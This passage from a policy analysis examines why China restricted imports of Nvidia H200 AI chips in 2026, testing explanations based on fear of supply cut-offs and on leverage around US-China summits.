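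The feared cut-off came in November, when the supply of licensed H200s stopped without a public explanation. Xiang Ligang, who had warned of this and predicted that China would import very few H200s, was more accurate than most of the analysts who expected large sales. The cut-off would have caused serious trouble for a company that had built its plans around 100,000 H200s, but one that had received 10,000 could carry on much as before.

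Beijing was right about the danger, but that does not prove that the danger explains its policy. The same fear was also a reason to stockpile chips, which Beijing mostly did not do from May to November. Nvidia's revenue suggests that Chinese companies had paid for only a small part of the chips in Hong Kong, and that the rest were not a secure emergency reserve because Nvidia could send them to customers in other countries.

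Distrust of supply could still explain the restrictions if officials feared dependence more than they valued a reserve. Reuters attributed the restrictions to concern about dependence on American technology, but that concern covers both CUDA's hold on Chinese developers and Washington's power to stop deliveries, so it supports the protection explanation at least as much. The unexplained American change that prompted the guidance in May is better evidence for distrust of supply, though how strong depends on what the change was. For instance, a new condition that let Washington withdraw licences at short notice would have given Chinese officials a clear reason to tell companies to wait.

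### Leverage after the summits

If Beijing was holding back the H200 as a bargaining chip, it should have allowed more after an American concession and less after an American refusal. The Beijing summit in May produced no relief from technology controls, and the first relaxation came nearly two months later.

The United States had shown some restraint by then. In June Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had put off adding DeepSeek, the memory maker ChangXin and more than 100 others to the Entity List of companies that American suppliers cannot sell to without a licence. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained to Kessler in July that the department had added no Chinese company to an export control list since October, the longest gap in over a decade. He accused Trump of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip". Chinese officials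 could have rewarded this restraint in July by letting in some H200s.

The dates make that unlikely. Meeks says the restraint began in October 2025, around the time of the trade truce, so Beijing was already benefiting from it when it blocked the H200 in January. The sources for the July plan mentioned Chinese demand but not an American favour.

This explanation fits the events of the autumn no better. Xi visited Washington in September, and Beijing still did not approve large imports. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) noted that Washington issued its November rules while Trump was preparing to meet Xi again. The American government was evidently willing to tighten controls days before a summit, even with hundreds of thousands of unsold H200s in Hong Kong. If Beijing was refusing imports to soften American policy, the refusal was not working.

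Goujon and McGuire could fairly answer that a tactic can fail and still have been the motive, and that Beijing lost little by keeping the chips in reserve for a later deal. But their explanation remains only a possibility without some sign of what Beijing was asking for in return. There is no known Chinese offer from February to November 2026 to admit more H200s in exchange for the high-bandwidth memory that officials had requested in 2025, for chipmaking equipment or for anything else.
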